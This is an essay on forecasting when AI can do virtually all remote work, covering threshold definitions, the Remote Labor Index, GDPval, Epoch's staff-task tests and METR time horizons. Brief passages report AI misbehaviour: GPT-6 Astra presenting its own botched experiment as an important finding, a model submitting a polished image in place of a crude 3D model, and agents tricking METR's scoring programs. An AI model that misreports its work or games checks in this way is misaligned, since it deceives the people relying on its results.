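# Forecasting when AI can do remote work, run industry and win wars

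## Capability thresholds and what it means to be able to do remote work

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, and to judge how much confidence that date deserves. Much of the recent work addresses two questions: when AI could do any job that a person does through a computer, and how much later it could do everything else that an economy or an army does, such as digging ore, building power stations, running chip factories, supplying troops and fighting. The first question concerns remote work, which is work a person can do entirely through a computer, without being physically present. It includes programming, bookkeeping, translation and much of law and finance, but not bricklaying.

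Answering either question means giving a date for a capability threshold, a defined level of ability that AI either has or has not reached, whether or not anyone uses it. The best-known name for such a threshold is artificial general intelligence (AGI), but people have used it to mean very different things. METR's *AGI*, a guide to the term from a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, includes a 1997 definition from writing on international security. Under that definition, AGI is AI usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Today the term commonly means AI that matches or exceeds people at the vast majority of cognitive tasks, which leaves out factories and armies. A reader who mistakes a forecast of AGI in today's sense for a forecast of AGI in the 1997 sense could be wrong by years.

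### What a forecast contains

A forecast of when AI will reach a threshold is a probability distribution over dates, and forecasters usually report a few points on it. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. These dates are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and Alexander thinks the 50th, called the median, is as likely to be too early as too late. The median can differ from the most likely date. Alexander's single most probable scenario has AI reaching the threshold in 2031, and the median is later because the distribution has a long tail of later dates.

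Because of that tail, subtracting one milestone's median date from another's can misstate the typical wait between them. Suppose a first milestone is equally likely to take one, two or six years, and a second is equally likely to take one, two or six years more. The median wait for each step is two years. But the median total across the nine equally likely combinations is seven years, so the second milestone's median date is five years after the first's, even though the median gap between them is only two. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes this correction to his own forecasts in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Two of his median dates are about 3.5 years apart, but he expects a typical wait of about 1.75 years between the milestones if the first arrives before 2035.

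Forecasts also depend on conditions that forecasters have not always stated. The AI Futures Project (2026), a group that publishes a quantitative model of AI progress, conceded that it had been unclear about its own. Its supplementary material implied that its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some of its authors explicitly made no such allowance. Its dates now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it. Greenblatt also mostly excludes aggressive government action, but he does account for ordinary regulatory obstacles. If a government halted AI development next year and the dates slipped, that would not prove either forecast wrong, because neither was meant to cover that case.

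The wording of a threshold can change a forecast by decades. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median of 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task, and of 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. These medians are 69 years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks, so the first milestone should bring the second with it or nearly so. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that definitions matter more the closer a forecaster thinks the milestone is, because when the median is only a few years away, a change of definition can easily double or triple the time remaining.

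### Being able to do a job and being used for it

AI may be able to do a job for years before any employer uses it for that job. Alexander calls this lag the diffusion gap, and measures it from when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it does at least half of them. He gives even odds that the gap lasts less than ten years. He compares AI to the personal computer, which took about twenty years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being present in most jobs. Early AI has spread faster than the PC did. He thinks the gap could be longer mainly because of regulation, and shorter mainly because a sufficiently able AI could do much of the installation work itself, including IT support, security and staff training.

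Commenting on a set of forecasts by Greenblatt, someone who works with language models outside the big laboratories similarly guessed that "a year or ten" would pass between laboratories demonstrating the ability and AI performing most remote work. On this view, an employer switches only when AI is so much better that nobody in charge can find a reason to wait, which happens later than when AI passes the median worker or even the best one the employer could afford. Greenblatt answered that AI progress would probably accelerate massively once AI sped up the work of AI researchers, and might go from fast, cheap software engineers to wildly superhuman systems in one or two years. The commenter accepted this but still expected AI to take a while to spread to ordinary workplaces.

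*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, splits the case for slow change into a capabilities gap, a reliability gap and an adoption gap. The adoption gap covers the slow work of redesigning firms around AI, so it is clearly about deployment. Where reliability belongs is less obvious, but it should count as part of capability. A worker who produces excellent accounts four weeks in five and invents the figures in the fifth cannot do the job, and the same standard should apply to a machine.

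Some apparent disagreements shrink once we separate what AI can do in a laboratory from its effect on the economy. The essay series AI as Normal Technology predicts that AI will change the economy over decades, and its 2026 piece *What will be left for us to work on?* argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Someone could accept that and still expect the laboratory milestone within a few years. The real disagreement is over whether AI that improves itself would break this pattern of gradual change, a possibility the same piece takes seriously.

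As of December 2026, the leading systems work as agents, which are programs built around an AI model that take a goal, operate software through many steps and hand back a result. OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra filling in online forms, updating customer records, and installing software and fixing the problems that appear on screen. It scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Agents could already do much larger tasks by early 2026 on software projects with easy, automatic checks, when Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing instructions and got what looked like three to twelve months of useful human work from them. They do worse at office work without such checks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave agents the regular tasks of their own employer, the research group Epoch AI, and the best two met 65% of the items on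 which Epoch would judge an employee. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capability, and none met the employee standard. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business-school professor Mollick (2026) calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI, often expert but well behind people in places, with gaps that are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports, from METR's evaluations, that the abilities that matter for AI research are rising fast and getting harder to measure.

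### Rival definitions of the threshold

The remote-work threshold is the point at which AI can do virtually all remote work at least as well as the people who do it. Several well-known milestones sound similar but differ in ways that change the forecast date.

One of the most quoted descriptions is the "drop-in remote worker" of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. *AI and Its Consequences* uses his description of an agent that joins a company, goes through onboarding like a new hire, messages colleagues on Slack, uses the company's software and submits changes to its code. The paper would count such an agent even if an AI company kept it for internal use. The description covers how the AI fits into a workplace but not how many kinds of job it can do, so an AI that could only do the work of a competent junior programmer would satisfy most of it. Aschenbrenner also predicted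 AI able to automate "basically all cognitive jobs", by which he meant all jobs that could be done remotely. A participant discussing the forecasting question *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* could not tell whether this was the same prediction or a stronger one. As worded, it is stronger, and it is the only one of the two that amounts to the remote-work threshold.

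Alexander supplies the missing number by setting the threshold at AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. But knowledge work and remote work only partly overlap. A laboratory chemist is a knowledge worker who has to stand at a bench, while a data-entry clerk works entirely through a computer but isn't what most people mean by a knowledge worker. The remaining 10% would also be the jobs hardest for AI, so a 99% threshold may be reached a good deal later.

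OpenAI's 2018 charter, which METR's guide also covers, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". This isn't limited to work done on computers, so whether an AI without a body could qualify depends on whether computer work makes up more than half of the value of all work. Compared with the remote-work threshold, the charter requires a smaller share of the work it covers ("most" rather than "virtually all") but a higher standard of performance ("outperform" rather than "as well as"). It is therefore unclear which definition is harder to meet, and we can infer little about one from a forecast date for the other.

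Anthropic's term is "powerful AI", which its chief executive Dario Amodei described as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and equipped with every interface a person working virtually has, including video, mouse and keyboard. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt tried to turn this description into something a forecaster could check. He concluded that such an AI should, among other things, be able to automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, or the remote tasks within white-collar jobs. It need not automate them all at once, since there might not be enough computing power. His own forecasts have used the phrase AIs "capable enough to automate virtually all remote workers", which comes closest to the remote-work threshold as defined above.

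The AI Futures Project's milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. One reader complained that a definition containing "virtually" is useless until someone says how much the word covers, and compared it to predicting spaceships that go "almost" the speed of light, where 99% takes far more energy than 98%. For the purposes of its model, the group replaces that phrase with a thought experiment, described in a footnote. An AI placed in the present day, with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, counts as TED-AI if it could then fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at the same time, but it must be able to do any 10% of them on half of the country's AI computing power.

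The definition fixes the jobs as they are today, so the target does not move as people reorganise their work around AI. The three months allow for custom tools and training, so TED-AI, unlike Aschenbrenner's new hire, does not have to be useful immediately. The limit on computing power rules out an AI that could do a lawyer's job only by tying up a whole data centre. The limit is still loose, because an AI that only just met it would need all of the country's AI chips to fill a fifth of remote jobs, and nearly five times that many to fill 95% of them. AI could therefore pass the threshold while most remote workers kept their jobs, because there would be too few chips to replace them.

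Greenblatt worries that the test is weaker than its makers intended, and he seems to be right. Most remote jobs don't require a top expert, so an AI could take over 95% of them and still be worse than the best human at designing a drug or proving a theorem. He therefore adds the requirement that, in any reasonably important field of research and development, an employer should prefer the AI to the top human expert for work that needs no physical handling. TED-AI thus has two thresholds, because the verbal definition with Greenblatt's addition sets a higher bar than the job test, which is the most exact version anyone has given of the remote-work threshold.

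### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

All of these definitions compare an AI's performance with a worker's. Cotra instead considers a whole sector of the economy and compares how much its output would fall if the people disappeared with how much it would fall if the machines did.

If nobody could do any farm work from tomorrow, ploughs and combine harvesters would sit idle and farm output would fall by 100%, as it would have a thousand years ago. If farmers instead lost their machines and had to work like medieval peasants, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines are complements, each making the other more productive. Machinery can therefore raise output enormously even if it can't produce anything without people. Cotra uses the term "adequacy" for the first point at which removing people would reduce output by less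 than 100%. At that point, the machines can produce something unaided, however slowly and badly.

Parity comes when losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people. Suppose a firm of analysts produces 100 reports a month with its staff and its AI together. Output would fall by 60% without the people, to 40 reports, and by 80% without the AI, to 20. The firm has passed adequacy, since the AI can produce some reports alone, and it has reached parity, since the AI is the greater loss. But the people still raise output from 40 reports to 100, presumably because they remain better at some things the AI does poorly. An earlier milestone of Cotra's, which she called full automation of AI research, required that removing the technical staff slow progress by less than 25%. This firm would be far from meeting that standard, since removing its people would cut output by 60%.

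The last grade is supremacy, where removing the people raises output. Chess reached this grade some time ago. A person paired with a chess program can still draw against another program by deferring to the machine on every move, but the person contributes nothing, and leaving them out would produce more wins per dollar.

Greenblatt uses a different baseline for parity, asking whether a field would be better off firing all its people than going back to the AI of 2020. This baseline changes little for office work, but for physical industry it settles what counts as AI. A farm would have 2020 tractors in either case, so the comparison counts only the advances in AI since then.

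The remote-work threshold is well above parity. At parity, people may still be better than AI at many important parts of the work, as the analysts were. At the threshold, this is true of virtually no remote job, so removing the people would make little or no difference to the work, and supremacy may be close. Forecasts of the two milestones should therefore not go on the same line of a chart. The AI Futures Project's Automated Coder, for instance, is a milestone for parity in a single occupation. It is defined as AI for which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

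People probably won't notice when AI reaches each of these grades. Cotra notes that no company would hand its research to AI when AI could barely do the work, so adequacy might pass unnoticed. Parity is also hard to observe, though less so, because the direct test is to fire everyone. The grades provide a common scale for very different activities. Cotra applies them to AI research and to AI production, meaning the whole chain of chips, factories, equipment and power plants behind AI systems. Greenblatt's broadest milestone is parity in that chain and in winning wars. Cotra thinks supremacy in production would carry over to practically any contest with a measurable physical outcome, and would be well past the point of self-sufficient AI, which could maintain itself and grow without humans.

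### Hard cases

An AI that does 95% of the tasks in a job and fails the rest has not automated the job. This matters for the TED-AI test, whose 95% threshold is a share of jobs, not tasks. If every remote job contained a few tasks that AI could not do, AI might handle 95% of all remote tasks and fully automate no jobs. How much that would matter to an employer depends on the pattern of failures. If the AI always fails the same tasks, one person could do the remaining 5% for twenty jobs, and nineteen people could lose their jobs without the threshold being met. If the failures are random, someone has to check everything. An AI that gets each task right 95% of the time, independently, will complete twenty in a row without a mistake only about 36% of the time, and Tawil points out that even at 99% a firm may have to check all of the output. Hong and colleagues treat a 65% score as a failed task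 for the same reason, since a person must still find and fix each mistake. They give basic charts as an example of a task where AI now meets their standard. Claude Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable one on the first try most of the time, so they dropped chart-making from the test, and Epoch partly automates that step.

Work is remote if the worker can do it through a computer, so an engineer designing a pump in CAD (computer-aided design) software is doing remote work even though the pump is physical. Much industrial and military research therefore falls inside the threshold. So does telling other people what to build or which experiment to run, which Amodei's description of powerful AI explicitly includes. Casting the pump falls outside the threshold, as does feeling by hand where a prototype vibrates. If good designs depend on feeling those vibrations, the engineer's job is only partly remote.

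A building surveyor who works from home and visits a site one day a month spends about 95% of their hours on desk work. Nobody can do the whole job through a computer, so a count of remote jobs, such as the one in the TED-AI test, leaves it out. Greenblatt's reading of Anthropic's prediction counts those desk hours, because it includes the remote tasks within white-collar jobs. Under Alexander's definition, the surveyor is a knowledge worker whom a bodiless AI cannot fully replace. Such jobs are common. Mollick restricts his definition of AGI to intellectual tasks done with a computer, and remarks that this excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. Once AI could do all remote work, an employer could give it the surveyor's desk work and pay somebody else for the visits, so reaching the threshold would also affect many jobs that are not fully remote.

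The definitions give the least guidance on cost. Suppose an AI does an accountant's work perfectly but costs ten times the accountant's salary. It passes a capability threshold in the plain sense because it has the ability, even though nobody has a reason to deploy it. But with no limit on cost, the threshold becomes too easy to meet, since an AI might reach a good answer by producing thousands of attempts and paying experts to sort them. The TED-AI test limits computing power but not money. The AI accountant would pass if its price were high because chips were scarce that year, but could fail if each tax return took an enormous amount of computation. Greenblatt is stricter. In estimating how long a software task AI can complete, he gives the AI roughly the budget that a human doing the same work would cost. Prices already keep AI out of work that it might do well. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues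 (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks are not worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2.

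## Measuring AI on real remote-work projects

The most direct way to forecast when AI will reach the remote-work threshold is to give it work that a client once paid a person to do, have people judge the result, and extrapolate the pass rate. The main test of this kind is the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a set of 240 real freelance projects released in October 2025. The best score on it rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year.

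### How the Remote Labor Index works

Scale AI, the data company that helped build the index, chose freelance projects for the test because each one is self-contained. A freelancer gets a clear brief and a price and hands back a finished product, so an AI agent can attempt the same job alone.

According to the home page of Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the team gathered 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork and kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. Each project includes the client's brief, the files the freelancer worked from, the hours and price, and the freelancer's finished work, which serves as the gold standard. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and about $630.

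*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that built the index with Scale, gives examples of the projects. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone swapped for a marquise cut, plus photorealistic pictures of it in two colours of gold. Another supplied a voice-over and wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. A third sent a scanned plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a dimensioned floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Other projects involve audio, data analysis and web applications.

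The projects span 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The team left out physical labour, work whose success can be judged only over a long period (such as raising a website's search ranking), and work that requires direct interaction with the client (such as customer service and tutoring).

Three trained evaluators independently compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as meeting the brief at least as well. The majority verdict stands, and Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement among evaluators. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. There is no partial credit, so a 60-second advertisement with ten broken seconds fails. Because early agents failed almost every project, the team also compares agents with one another in pairs. In those comparisons, newer models improved while the automation rate barely moved.

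The first agents failed in basic ways. Evaluators found amateurish work in 45.6% of failed projects, missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%, corrupt or wrongly formatted files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies in 14.8%, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Some projects failed in several ways. The few successes were mostly in creating sound effects, separating vocals from music, designing logos and advertisements, writing reports, and retrieving data.

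### From six projects to ninety-nine

The best agent at launch, Manus, passed six projects. The record hardly changed for months, then rose quickly. The last column of this table shows each score converted to a number of projects.

| System | Published | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | before July 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
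| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The November scores come from comparisons that Anthropic published with Fable 5.2, as reported by the industry analyst Hinchcliffe (2026) in *The Looming Labor Cliff*. The record depends heavily on one line of models. Fable 5.2 passed about twice as many projects as the next best system, and the scores of OpenAI's models alone rose much more slowly.

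The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that evaluators had judged only 218 of Fable 5's projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Its first published score, based on those projects, was 16.1%. The score would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all the rest. The Decoder also points out that newer models do not always score higher. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%, less than several older systems.

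A higher pass rate also doesn't mean typical work is good. The Center for AI Safety thought a client would have rejected all three of the Fable 5 samples it showed in July. One sample, a ring, was far better than earlier attempts but had crude, rounded prongs.

### Long projects and automatic judges

The July update also tested an assumption behind other forecasts, that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. The time horizon, covered in the next section, is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI succeeds at a stated rate, and it makes sense only if that assumption holds. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long the professionals had taken, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length.

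The Center accepts that longer tasks are harder for AI in some fields, including coding, but not across remote work in general. AI still fails at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly, and at play-testing games in real time. Yet current models can finish some digital art and programming tasks in minutes that would take a person hours. Those hours partly reflect how slowly people write and draw by hand, a limit that AI doesn't share. The projects AI still fails are therefore not necessarily the long ones, and getting better at long tasks may not enable it to complete them.

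In the other experiment, the team built an automatic judge because human evaluation is slow and expensive. The judge, an AI agent, opened both pieces of work in the proper software and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The team adjusted its strictness until it agreed with people on four earlier systems, which had passed 3.3% of projects on average. Then they applied it to two models they hadn't used for this adjustment. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the 6.25% that people had accepted, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the 8.33% that people had accepted.

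The automatic judge still put the models in nearly the right order, so it can show which of two agents is better. But its absolute scores were so inflated that Opus 4.8 would have appeared to beat the 15.8% that human judges later gave Fable 5's work. The Center attributes the inflation to the fact that judging this work takes the same skills as doing it. On the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, while its actual 3D model was a crude, untextured block. A judge would catch this only by opening the 3D model and looking around it, and current agents are poor at operating that kind of software. As models get better at producing work that looks finished, an automatic judge calibrated on less capable models could become even less accurate, which is a reason to distrust any steep trend in office work that only a machine has graded.

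### Extrapolating the pass rate

The best RLI score has doubled about every three months since launch, but that cannot continue for long, because two more doublings from 41.3% would give 165%. Forecasters who extrapolate a percentage usually convert it to odds first. The odds are the number of passes for each failure, p/(1 − p) for a pass rate p, and they can grow without limit while the percentage stays below 100. If the odds multiply at a steady rate, their logarithm, called the log-odds, rises in a straight line.

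At 2.5%, an agent passes one project for every 39 it fails. At 15.8%, it passes one for every 5.3. The odds therefore rose by a factor of about 7.3 in the roughly eight months between the launch and the July 2026 results, or 28% a month. If they kept rising at that rate:

- a pass rate of 50% (even odds) needs a further factor of 5.3, which takes about 7 months;
- 90% (nine to one) needs a factor of 48, which takes about 16 months;
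- 99% (ninety-nine to one) needs a factor of 528, which takes about 25 months.

Counted from the start of July 2026, those dates are January 2027, October 2027 and August 2028. Going from 90% to 99% takes longer than going from 15.8% to 50%, although it covers far fewer projects.

We can check this line against a later result. It predicts a best score of about 35% in early November 2026, and Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. The forecast was close, though slightly too slow, which is some evidence for the method. But one success over four months is weak evidence about the next two years, and the dates change a lot when we change the inputs. Each line in this table starts from 2.5% at the end of October 2025 and runs through a different later score.

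| Later score | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 15.8%, July 2026 | January 2027 | October 2027 | August 2028 |
| Opus 4.8, 8.3%, July 2026 | October 2027 | December 2028 | March 2030 |
| Fable 5.2, 41.3%, November 2026 | December 2026 | August 2027 | May 2028 |

The middle row shows what a forecaster would have calculated in July if the government had restricted Fable 5 before anyone could test it. Without that one model, the forecast date for reaching 99% would have been about a year and a half later.

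The starting point is just as uncertain, because it is based on six projects. If we treat the 240 projects as a sample of all such work, six passes are compatible with a true rate from about 1.2% to 5.3%. The July line reaches 99% within 18 months if it starts from the lower figure, and in 42 months if it starts from the higher one. The Scale Labs leaderboard gives no confidence interval for the automation rate.

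The test conditions changed as well. At launch, each agent worked in a standard set-up with at most $30 to spend per project. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety was running each model in its own maker's coding tool, on a virtual desktop with more than thirty professional applications, for up to 24 hours. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose computation cost more. The leaderboard lists no model under both the old and new conditions, so readers can't tell from it how much of the rise came from better models rather than better tools and more money. Prices also complicate the comparison, because a fixed budget buys more work from a cheaper model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models cost less to run than the previous versions.

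For some purposes the mixture does no harm. An employer, for example, cares what AI can do with the best available tools, and those tools will keep improving. But the mixture is a problem for forecasts, because some of these gains can happen only once. A tester can add a first critic to an agent only one time. Raising the budget from $30 to $150 also leaves only $50 before it reaches the $200 that the median client paid a person.

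The last few per cent of projects may differ in kind from the rest. Fitting a straight line in log-odds means assuming that the projects' difficulties follow a smooth bell curve and that AI moves across it at a steady speed. If thirty of the 240 projects need an ability that models lack entirely, such as hearing music precisely enough to write it down, the line would bend and the score would stall at about 87% until models gained that ability, when it could jump.

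It is also unclear what a competent freelancer would score. The evaluators compare each submission with work that a client has already accepted, and a second freelancer would presumably lose some of those comparisons. If professionals would score 80% against one another's work, an AI that scored 80% would match them, and one that scored 99% would be far better. So even if the line is right, AI may match people on these projects before the 99% date.

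### GDPval and the missing economic effects

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers office work more evenly. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in large sectors of the US economy, and experts compare a model's output with a professional's. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes GDPval as a careful effort by hundreds of experts that probably cost millions of dollars, and as the benchmark one would most expect to give early warning of automation.

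Models caught up with the experts almost at once. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, matched them, and Epoch thought that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably surpassed them by February 2026. Yet the economic effects of AI remained small. Epoch concluded that GDPval was falling short as a leading indicator and blamed a problem common to benchmarks. They use clean tasks with clear endings so that people can run them quickly and often, while actual work is full of vague goals and untidy materials.

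Slow adoption could also explain the missing effects, since employers may not have started using an ability that already existed. But the same GPT-5.2 that matched experts on GDPval successfully completed at most 2.5% of the projects in the RLI. Even an eager employer could not have handed over whole commissions of that kind, so a lack of ability was at least part of the reason. The two results are compatible because a model can match experts at writing reports from supplied materials and still fail at animation. The RLI includes a lot of 3D modelling, animation and audio, which may suit language models less than ordinary office documents do.

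Kan and colleagues criticize GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields. Their own benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This selection makes sense for finding where the newest models are worth their price, but it is wrong for forecasting when AI will reach the remote-work threshold, which requires AI to do virtually all remote work, including work for which nobody would pay for the best model.

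### Epoch's tests on its own staff's work

Epoch responded to the weaknesses of benchmarks by trying to use AI for its own work, accepting a less rigorous test. In early 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, chose three tasks and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get an agent to do each one.

The first task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters, which Ho thought would take a person several days. The agent produced a working site, but its predictions were badly wrong. The second was to write a newsletter article from supplied data. After two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, the draft still had so many small faults that Ho would rather have started again. The third was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, a tedious job of about two hours. One agent struggled to copy and paste the text. Another copied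 the main text but made up the footnotes.

Ho gave even odds that AI would manage the website by about the end of 2027, the copying by the middle of 2028 and the article by late 2028 or early 2029. Ho thus expected AI to manage the website, which is several days' work for a programmer, before the copying, which takes a person two hours. The RLI shows the same mismatch between human effort and difficulty for AI. Ho did not expect to be out of a job by 2029, because the three tasks are only part of it. Once AI does them well, Ho expects to spend the time on whatever it still does badly. For example, Epoch's staff prepare questions for podcast guests. If AI wrote better questions, the scarce skill would become following up on the answers during the conversation, which nobody had thought to list as a task. Ho thinks forecasts that reduce a job to a known task and predict when AI will do that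 task will usually be too early.

The larger October 2026 version tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch would be content to automate a task only at a score of 100%, while the leaders averaged 65%, as the previous section reported.

The mistakes show why the missing third matters. Hong and colleagues describe GPT-6 Astra running a pilot experiment on other AI models. Astra allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who trusted the write-up would have believed a false result, however good the other two thirds were. In general, the models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgement or picking up a style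 from examples.

In the November round, Hong found that Fable 5.2 had moved well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, averaging 82% against 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's general index of AI capability. Neither met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached contractor level in analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main finding. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

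In the same month, Fable 5.2 passed 41% of the RLI's projects and none of Epoch's tasks. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap, since a model with a 41% chance of passing each of ten independent tasks would fail all ten only about once in 200 attempts. Epoch's tasks call for more research judgement than most freelance commissions. Its standard is probably also stricter, because it has to put its name to the result, while a freelance client only wants a usable one-off product.

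Epoch's scores would also be hard to extrapolate. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that AI has mastered, as it did with basic charts, the remaining tasks will always be ones AI fails. A forecaster who looked only at the number of tasks passed could see zero every year while Epoch handed more and more of its work to AI.

### Which test comes nearest to the threshold

Of the three, the RLI comes nearest to the remote-work threshold. It tests AI on whole pieces of paid work, measures whether the result would be accepted in place of a professional's, and still has room for scores to rise. It is the best available reply to the forecaster Ege Erdil's objection that no existing trend measures remote work as a whole, but only a partial one. Freelance commissions are the part of remote work that is easiest to hand to a stranger, because someone has already decided what needs doing, written it down and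 collected the files. The worker doesn't need to know the company or remember last month's decisions. The RLI also excludes customer service and tutoring, which leaves out large groups of remote workers. The *Remote Labor Index* entry in Epoch AI's catalogue of benchmarks carries the label "Not enough info".

GDPval covers more ordinary occupations than the RLI, but it saturated early, so it is nearly useless for predicting when future events will happen. Epoch's tests come closest to what an employer demands of its own staff, but they cover one small research organisation, whose work is unlike that of an insurance office or a call centre.

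An RLI score of 90% in the second half of 2027, which two of the three lines above imply, would therefore be a milestone only for self-contained commissions. Most remote workers are employees, and part of their job is working out what the brief should be. The RLI can't measure how much later AI will be able to do this, because it includes only projects for which the client had already worked out the brief.

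## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon measures the length of task an AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would take. Unlike a pass rate, it has no ceiling. The best AI's time horizon rose from a few seconds in 2019 to at least 16 hours in 2026. Forecasters often predict when AI will reach the remote-work threshold by extending this growth until it reaches tasks of a month or a year. The growth is well established for software tasks, but extending it to virtually all remote work requires several more assumptions, some of which look weak.

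### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with full instructions and a program that scores the result. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. Typically about four people attempt each task. METR combines the successful times using the geometric mean, which is less affected by a single very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), note in their reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, that METR has no valid timings for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded. For those tasks,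 METR uses an expert's estimate.

An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR's staff look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program. The last step is to fit a curve to the successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes people time t. The left side is the log-odds, which the previous section used for pass rates. A higher α means a more capable AI, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. At a 50% chance of success the log-odds are zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the odds are four to one and the log-odds are about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

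Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and each doubling of task length halves its odds of success. It would succeed on 33% of 32-hour tasks, 67% of eight-hour tasks and 80% of four-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be four hours.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the odds on individual tasks vary widely. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task doesn't make it longer. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out.

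### How fast the horizon has grown

In March 2025, METR estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced the 228-task suite in January 2026, gave a similar long-run doubling time of 196 days, but 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The older suite of 170 tasks had given 165 and 109 days for the same two periods, so the estimated speed depends on the choice of tasks. Estimates for individual models are more sensitive to that choice. When METR changed the suite, GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

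| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

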